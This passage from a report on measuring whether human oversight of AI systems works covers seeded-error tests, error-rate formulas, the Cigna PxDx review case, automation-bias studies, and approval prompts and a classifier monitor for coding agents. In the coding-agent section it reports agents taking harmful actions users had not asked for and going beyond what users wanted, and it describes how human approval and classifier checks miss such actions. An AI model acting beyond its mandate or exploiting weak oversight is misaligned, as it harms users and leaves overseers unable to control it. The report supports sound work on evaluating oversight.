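| The tool misreads a foreign diploma | Low scores for qualified applicants with foreign diplomas | A reviewer marks the score as wrong and enters a fair one |
| The tool cannot open a file format | An application in an unreadable format | Somebody answers the alert before the rejection would go out |
| An update shifts all scores overnight | A copied batch in which every score is 15 points too low | Somebody stops the batch |
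| Applicants with career breaks score lower as a group | A month of copied data with this gap added | Somebody finds the gap in the monthly figures and contacts the vendor |

Only the diploma scenario gives a percentage, because the tester can plant dozens of such files. The others are drills that the organisation passes or fails as a whole. The employer should also time them, because a reviewer who stops the shifted batch after six days has missed the five-day hold.

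Seeding covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought of, which is a particular problem for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, and that most deployers cannot afford to test its many steps comprehensively. It also argues that people who check only an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors. If the employer replaces the scoring tool with an agent, the tester should plant errors in the agent's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, the agent could look up the wrong university and still arrive at a plausible score.

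### Calculating the errors that remain

Suppose the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong, the detection rate is *d* and the wrongful override rate is *f*. After review, two kinds of error remain: the wrong outputs that the overseer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the correct outputs that the overseer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is their sum:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

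Review helps only if this sum is smaller than *e*, which means that the overseer must correct more outputs than they spoil: *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

In an illustrative test, the two reviewers read 260 files, catch 48 of 60 seeded errors and wrongly change 4 of 200 correct scores. Their detection rate is 80% and their wrongful override rate is 2%. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, every 1,000 files contain 50 errors. The reviewers miss 10 of them and wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct scores, which leaves 29 errors, or 2.9%. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, they miss 2 of the 10 errors and wrongly change about 20 correct scores, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.2%. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases (0.02 / 0.82).

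The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but with a better tool they have fewer errors to catch and more correct scores to change by mistake. An employer should therefore repeat the calculation after every update that improves the tool.

A sample of 60 seeded errors leaves much uncertainty about an overseer's detection rate. If the overseer catches 48 of them, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88% by Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate it. An employer that set its pass mark at 70% could not yet be confident that the overseer had met it. With 16 out of 20, the rate would also be 80%, but the interval would run from 58% to 92%.

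The uncertainty about wrongful overrides has a larger effect. For 4 out of 200, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the break-even point would rise to 5.9%, and review would make a tool with a 5% error rate less accurate. At that error rate, one extra percentage point of wrongful overrides does as much damage as losing 19 points of detection. A test should therefore include many more correct outputs than seeded errors. A test with only wrong scores couldn't measure wrongful overrides, and a reviewer could pass it by distrusting everything.

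An employer whose tool has become very accurate may want to stop routine review, which also requires evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies the standard statistical rule that after *k* checked outputs without an error, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. To show that the tool's error rate is below the 2.4% break-even point, the employer would need 122 correct files in a row. Even a tool that errs in 1% of cases would achieve this only about three times in ten.

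The formula applies only to the files that a person reads, and the two reviewers read 120 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. If the tool errs in 5% of cases and the reviewers pick files at random, they see 6 errors, correct about 5 and spoil about 2 correct scores, so the day's total falls from 50 errors to about 47. If a selection rule picks 120 files of which 18 contain errors, the total falls to about 38. Perfect reviewers picking files at random would only reduce it to 44. For this employer, choosing files better would therefore reduce errors more than further training.

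### Weighting errors by harm

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Take the tool with a 1% error rate, where the reviewers catch 8 errors and spoil about 20 correct scores per 1,000 files. Suppose each caught error is a qualified applicant whom the tool would have rejected, and each spoiled score leads to an interview with someone unsuitable. The review then saves 8 people from an unfair rejection and adds about 20 wasted interviews. It is worth having if the employer considers an unfair rejection more than about two and a half times as bad as a wasted interview, and most people would. But if the reviewers' mistakes consist of rejecting qualified people whom the tool had passed, the review causes about 20 unfair rejections and prevents only 8. The test report should therefore state whether each override passed or rejected the applicant.

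Lijo uses the same approach for time. He calculates how long an error must take to deal with before the decision changes, rather than assuming a figure. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. An employer can report its oversight test in the same way, and its managers, works council or regulator can then debate how much weight to give an error without disputing the arithmetic.

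An average detection rate can also hide poor detection of the most harmful errors. The 48 catches out of 60 might consist of 40 out of 40 wrong postcodes and 8 out of 20 misread diplomas. The detection rate for diplomas would then be 40%, with an interval from about 22% to 61%. The tester should set a separate pass mark for each serious scenario and plant enough errors of each kind to judge whether the overseer meets it.

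People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. The tester knows that the seeded scores are wrong but also has to be sure that the other 200 are right. One method is to have two experienced recruiters score the files without seeing the tool's result, then use only the files they agree on. This removes the difficult cases, which makes the test easier than the job.

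### Why reviewers do better in a test than at work

Reviewers usually know they are being tested, which makes them more careful. They also don't face a backlog of several hundred files during the test. A simple check is to compare the time they spend per file in the test and at work. If they spend six minutes in the test and 43 seconds at work, the detection rate from the test does not apply to their work.

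An employer could hide the test by planting errors in real applicants' files in the live queue and relying on the five-day hold to remove them. This goes against AESIA's advice, and one failure of the hold would hurt those applicants. Invented applicants are safer because a missed error harms nobody, although the employer has to delete their files before they distort the vacancy's statistics.

Another reason is that test files contain far more errors than real ones. In the illustrative test, 23% of the files were wrong, compared with 5% at work. People who rarely find anything tend to look less carefully, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

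Lijo's model gives one explanation of why even a sensible reviewer would behave in this way. The reviewer weighs the minutes spent on checking against the cost of missing an error. Checking pays only if the error rate is above a threshold, *t* = *k* / (*c* − *r*), where *k* is the average time needed to find an error that is there, *c* is the cost of a missed error and *r* is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. Above the threshold, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*e*/*t*), which implies a detection rate of 1 − *t*/*e*. In Lijo's own example, *k* is 5, *c* is 600 and *r* is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The same reviewer would then perform very differently at different error rates:

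| Share of files with an error | Best checking time per file | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (the test) | 16.5 minutes | 96% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% |

These figures come from a model, not measurements, but they show why an employer should not put a detection rate from a test with many errors into the formula for a tool that is rarely wrong. The reviewer's belief about the error rate also matters. In the model, a reviewer who accepts a vendor's assurance that the tool errs in 0.5% of cases stops checking, even if the true rate is ten times higher. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI checked nine figures in each business brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

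The obvious remedy is to plant errors at a realistic rate, but this takes much longer. Planting 60 errors at a rate of 5% requires 1,200 files. At six minutes each, these take 120 hours to review, or ten working days for both reviewers, compared with just over two days for the 260-file test. A small employer might run the short test to find out which kinds of error its reviewers recognise, then spread a few invented applicants over several months to see whether they stay alert.

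The type of error also affects the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. A tester who plants scores of 0 or 999 is testing only for visible failures. A better planted error is a score of 52 for an applicant who deserves 75. The study is also a reason not to replace the test with a questionnaire about how confident reviewers feel.

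Langer and colleagues do not specify how often an organisation should test, but they mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. For the scoring tool, a change in workload should also trigger a test. A detection rate measured at 120 files a day is no longer valid if a manager raises the number to 300.

### Warning signs in the working records

Between tests, an organisation can check the records of ordinary work. AESIA's guide calls for the system to record both its proposed output and the person's final action. If the log also shows when a reviewer opened and closed each file, the organisation can calculate several warning signs from it, and an auditor can later sample the same log.

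The override rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. A rate close to zero can come from a reviewer who accepts everything or from a good reviewer with a very accurate tool. A higher rate can be just as misleading. The expected override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is 5.9% for the illustrative reviewers and a tool with a 5% error rate. A reviewer who catches no errors and wrongly changes 6.2% of the correct scores also has an override rate of 5.9%, but raises the error rate to 10.9%. To tell these reviewers apart, a second recruiter has to reread a random sample of both changed and accepted files without seeing the earlier decisions. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct scores.

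If a reviewer changes 8% of scores in the first hour of a shift and 3% in the last, fatigue is a likely explanation. But if the software puts borderline files at the top of the queue, the later files contain fewer errors. The employer can rule this out by shuffling the order. Detecting fatigue also takes time. Over 20 working days, a reviewer who reads 60 files a day gets through about 200 in each hour of the shift and changes about 12 of them. A drop from 12 changes in the first hour to 8 in the last could easily be chance.

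Clicks and scrolling are weak evidence that an overseer is paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that a person can keep interacting with a system out of routine, and that someone who hardly touches the keyboard may be reading carefully.

Time per case is more useful, at least when it is very short, because nobody can judge a document without reading it. Long times prove less, since a file can stay open during a phone call. Averages can also mislead, since a reviewer who spends twelve minutes on each of 30 files and no time on the next 30 averages six minutes. It is better to count the files that the reviewer closed faster than anyone could read them.

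### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known case of suspiciously short reviews comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna. The software checks the treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If they do not match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files, and one doctor described handling 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled.

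Cigna called the report misleading. In a rebuttal on its website, it described PxDx as simple sorting technology, without algorithms or AI, which it used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers and that treating doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. This is a serious objection to relying on review time alone, because comparing two codes takes very little time, just as a reviewer can confirm a missing driving licence in 30 seconds. But Cigna denied the claims on the grounds that the treatments were not medically necessary, and many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

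One of the denials shows what comparing codes can miss. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a Maryland man's deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

The records behind the story also don't show how often doctors disagreed with the software. The internal spreadsheet listed the number of PxDx cases for each doctor, and according to former Cigna doctors, these were all denials.

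Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of appealed denials were overturned. A high reversal rate is another warning sign, but people who appeal are not a random sample. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures applied to the same denials, 4% of them would be known mistakes, 1% would have been upheld on appeal, and nobody would have rechecked the other 95%.

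State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers asked Cigna for more information, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, and Cigna members filed a class action in California on 24 July 2023. On 31 March 2025, the judge ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The judge considered health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. He found that the plans' plain language conflicted with Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even provide oversight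 for the algorithm.

The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, and all claims by three plaintiffs who had no evidence against Cigna's statement that PxDx had not handled their bills. The remaining claims continued, although no one had tested how many wrong denials the doctors would have caught. Other organisations' logs of review times could therefore be used against them in court.

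In its formal answer of May 2025, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the two sides proposed a revised timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation.

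## What studies of human oversight have found

In 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Commission's research service tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, though they did not follow either very closely.

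### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The researchers, at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan in a game and decided how much of the proceeds to return, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model on the results. The "generic" model predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

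In the main experiment, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades, and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

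Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

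The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, however. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The professionals still passed on the AI's bias, even though they gave its advice too little weight to benefit from its predictions.

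The experiment also gave participants a reason not to correct that bias. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), so a professional who compensated for the bias could expect to earn less. Real recruiters may feel similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. However, the experiment used adding up numbers in place of a real job, and some participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics. It also included no deliberately wrong predictions, so it could not measure how often reviewers detect errors. The main lesson for employers is that they need to look for discrimination in the pattern of decisions, because telling reviewers about a bias did not make them resist it.

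### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Researchers can measure error detection directly by planting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites one such experiment with 2,784 participants. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves. The first three were either all right or all wrong. The other seven counted towards the score, and four of them were wrong.

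The researchers randomly varied three conditions, and none had much effect on accuracy. Seeing three wrong answers at the start did not make workers more careful, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected an answer rejected fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

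The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying a definition, although the definitions were at the bottom of the screen. Each type appeared in only a few tables, so the percentages would probably change with other tables. Still, a reviewer who catches typing errors may miss errors of judgement.

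Workers who liked AI missed more of its errors than sceptical workers did. Beck and colleagues recommend considering these attitudes when choosing reviewers, but fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. AESIA's forced error test counts an error as caught only if the overseer supplies the correct output, and this extra work may discourage people from reporting errors at all. An organisation could let reviewers flag a case with one click and have a colleague work out the correct result.

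*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a much-cited 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and co-authors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, next to a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, with 82.3% and 45.5%.

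The mammography study overstates how often the AI changed radiologists' minds, since some would have misread the same images unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. The mammography radiologists gave no answer before seeing the AI's, so this measure can't be calculated for them. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that people under time pressure relied on automation more in some studies and less in others.

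Roy and colleagues also collect two older findings. In one study, computer-aided detection software raised the share of cancers found by the least able readers of scans by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the share found by the six most able readers by 14.5 points. An average over all readers would have hidden this harm. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be deference to any confident advice. If so, a second human reviewer who sees the first one's verdict would show it too.

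Automation bias may be less common when people do their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. All four that found no bias had experts do realistic tasks. This suggests that laboratory experiments can exaggerate the problem, though the radiologists showed the bias when reading mammograms, which was their job.

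Training might also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For wrong advice alone, the estimates after controlling for background were 8.3% and 18.2%.

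The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524), so the count seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. The comparison also does not prove that military training caused the cadets' lower error rate. They volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the public did, and identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%. Controlling for practice scores did not remove the gap in error rates, but the groups may differ in other ways.

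### Approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents demand much more of an overseer, because they may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) contains the most detailed figures on how users respond. It explains why the company's coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each command. In auto mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

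Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users did push back on larger requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, though some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety. At some point, 62% of users had reduced the number of prompts by switching off permission checks altogether or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

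Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study, in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both missed the other 110.

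The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People call this pattern approval fatigue, in which a reviewer stops paying attention to what they are approving. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers probably scored lower because they were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and because nobody had asked them to look for dangerous commands. The result is a reasonable guide to what casual users do with permission prompts, but a poor one to what a trained overseer with a defined task could do. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this study. A test of oversight should measure these wrongful overrides too, so the comparison covers only half of what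 it should.

Anthropic's figures from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

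An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a lower approval rate of 93% and described the classifier more cautiously. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The article states that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement also recommends that users review such changes themselves. The data therefore support replacing frequent small approvals with the classifier, but they do not show that human review at well-chosen checkpoints is useless.

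### Where people and AI did better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors pooled more than a hundred experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It lost accuracy on decisions but gained on tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

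The meta-analysis compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow. A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone, and their joint results can still improve as the AI does. Two trials from 2026 illustrate the difference.

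Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied cases in which a court rules for a creditor because the debtor has not responded. The Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest US trial court, handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to justify refusal, but the court had refused none of them.

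In one study, researchers built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the passage in the case file it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and averaged about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with about 49 for those without it. They sometimes followed wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

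In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the AI, they were right in 91.7% of cases, compared with 83.2% without it, and took 18% less time. Less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points in accuracy and senior ones 4.4.

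| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt cases: last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debt cases: balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debt cases: debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Debt cases: request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Lung pathology: all four tasks | 83.2% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

The pathology row is the most relevant to judging human oversight. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and those 120 cover just 15 cases, because all eight pathologists read every case. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings, a detection rate of 21.7%, and matched the AI's wrong diagnosis in 93, or 77.5%. The harm was small by the stricter measure, which counts only the readings where the pathologist had been right without the AI. There were 12 of these among the 93. In the other 81, the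 pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

The pathologists were also wrong in about 340 of the 5,144 readings where the AI was right, a wrongful override rate of nearly 7%. The AI's error rate was only 2.3%, which by the residual-error formula leaves little room for a reviewer to help, and the pathologists raised it to 8.3%. Although the AI assisted the pathologists very well, they oversaw it poorly. A hospital could cite the trial to justify buying the software, but not to show that a pathologist's signature makes its output safe. It also could not use the trial to justify removing the pathologist, because the trial covered only four defined questions.

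In the debt cases, by contrast, students and assistant together did slightly better than either alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference from the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest this is because a person can check the answer faster than they can find it. Finding the date of a last payment may mean searching dozens of pages, but checking a highlighted quotation takes seconds. Legal requirements also have fairly definite answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI security auditors treat the output of other software, summarises earlier research consistent with this explanation, which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task.

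Permission prompts for coding agents usually don't make commands easy to check. The user sees a command but not necessarily which files it will affect or why the agent chose it, so checking it properly can take longer than writing it. An application score without reasons is also hard to check, because the reviewer must read the whole application to know whether a score of 52 is right.

### Loss of skill

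*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator practises less and knows less about the current situation. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, and those rare cases demand the most skill.

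The paper also describes a possible feedback loop with AI agents. Developers may treat user approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever what users approve differs from what is correct.

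The best experimental support comes from studies of people learning a skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills a person needs to oversee a coding agent. They also did not save significant time on average. The experiments do not show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is not evidence of that either, because it happened within single sessions and a break might reverse it.

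*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper without an experiment of its own, considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's figures give this reply some support, because they show users adapting by reviewing less. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

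### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Drawing on such evidence, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues in a 2022 article that 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, he argues, the policies not only fail but also let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The oversight rule then legitimizes a system that the agency should not have used at all.

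Wilson and colleagues apply the argument to marketing and call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also identify legal incentives for it. The EU's proposed directive on AI liability, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could therefore gain by adding a person to the process. The 2018 data protection guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment have made this harder, because adding a nominal reviewer no longer takes a decision outside Article 22.

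The studies support Green's first premise for some tasks and not for others. Anthropic's testers and the pathologists missed most wrong outputs, while the law students caught most of them. The claim that oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse systems is harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what they would have bought without the rules. The AI Act does not let a provider offer oversight in place of fixing a known fault. But the loophole Green describes will reappear in practice if inspectors accept the existence of an overseer as proof that oversight works. Green would require an agency to prove, before adoption, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the evidence to public review.

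A related criticism is that the overseer takes the blame for failures that the organisation made likely. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer protects the company by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

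The case also shows why the charge is not a complete defence. US accident investigators found that the probable cause was the driver looking at a phone instead of the road. They also found that Uber had contributed by supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their predictable tendency to stop paying attention to a car that usually drove itself. The AI Act fines providers and deployers, not the employee who does the reviewing, which removes part of the unfairness. Employers can still discipline the reviewer, so a reviewer who has 43 seconds per file should have that time limit in writing.

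### Designing the task so that checking works

Defenders of oversight reply that the poor results come from badly designed tasks. One remedy is to have the person record a decision before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The method also leaves a record of who changed their mind and why, but the person has to do the full task, so the AI no longer saves any reading time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance, so an employer may have to impose the method.

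A second approach is for agents to ask for approval less often, covering more work each time. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while software checks properties that need no judgement, such as whether a file is public. The person then makes fewer decisions, with more context for each. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with such decisions, though nobody has shown that they catch more of the dangerous actions this way.

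Other measures are organisational. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep the skill they need to judge the AI's output. It also recommends that they rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks, and gain nothing personally from approving an output. These proposals draw on research into attention and automation, but the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents. An organisation that adopts them should therefore measure its detection rate before and after.

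Better design can make human oversight effective for some tasks, especially those where the evidence is quick to check. This only partly answers Green's argument, because an organisation still needs to prove that its own task is one of them, as Green asks.

### Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

A different reply is that people should still have a human decision-maker, even if that person may not make decisions more accurate. One reason is accountability, since a named official can explain a refusal, answer questions in court and lose their job over it, and a model cannot. Another is appeal. People who use their GDPR right to human intervention in an automated decision can normally also give their point of view and contest the result. An applicant can then raise information the system did not use, such as a career break spent caring for a parent.

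The third reason is dignity. On this view, someone who loses a job opportunity or a benefit deserves to have another person consider their case, even if a machine would have reached the same result. This is a moral argument, so data on how often reviewers catch errors can't refute it. It is weaker when less is at stake, and few people would want a human to confirm a spam filter's decisions.

These reasons favour only some forms of oversight, and they do not justify nominal oversight. A reviewer who signs 800 rejections with one click cannot explain any of them, hears nothing from the applicants and considers none of their cases. Accountability and appeal may need only a few people with enough time and the power to change the outcome. Dignity, taken strictly, would require a person to look at every serious case, which the staffing calculation often rules out.

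Human discretion also has drawbacks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study believed they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's individual situation, yet they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. An appeal officer's decisions therefore need monitoring for bias as much as the model's do. Appeals also help only the people who make them, and Cigna's estimate for PxDx suggests that few people may do so.

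## Finding out whether an outside audit is required

Whether a company needs an outside audit depends mainly on what its AI system does and where people use it. Where no audit is required, a company may legally declare its own oversight arrangements adequate even if its reviewers miss most of the system's errors. In the EU, the providers of most high-risk AI systems assess themselves. In the United States, New York City requires outside audits of some hiring tools, and Illinois will require them for the largest AI developers from 2028, but no federal law requires them for AI developers in general.

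A company's own location matters less than where it sells its software or fills its jobs. A Californian vendor that sells recruitment software in Germany has to follow the EU's AI Act there, and a German employer that fills jobs at a New York City office has to follow the city's rule.

### The route under Article 43

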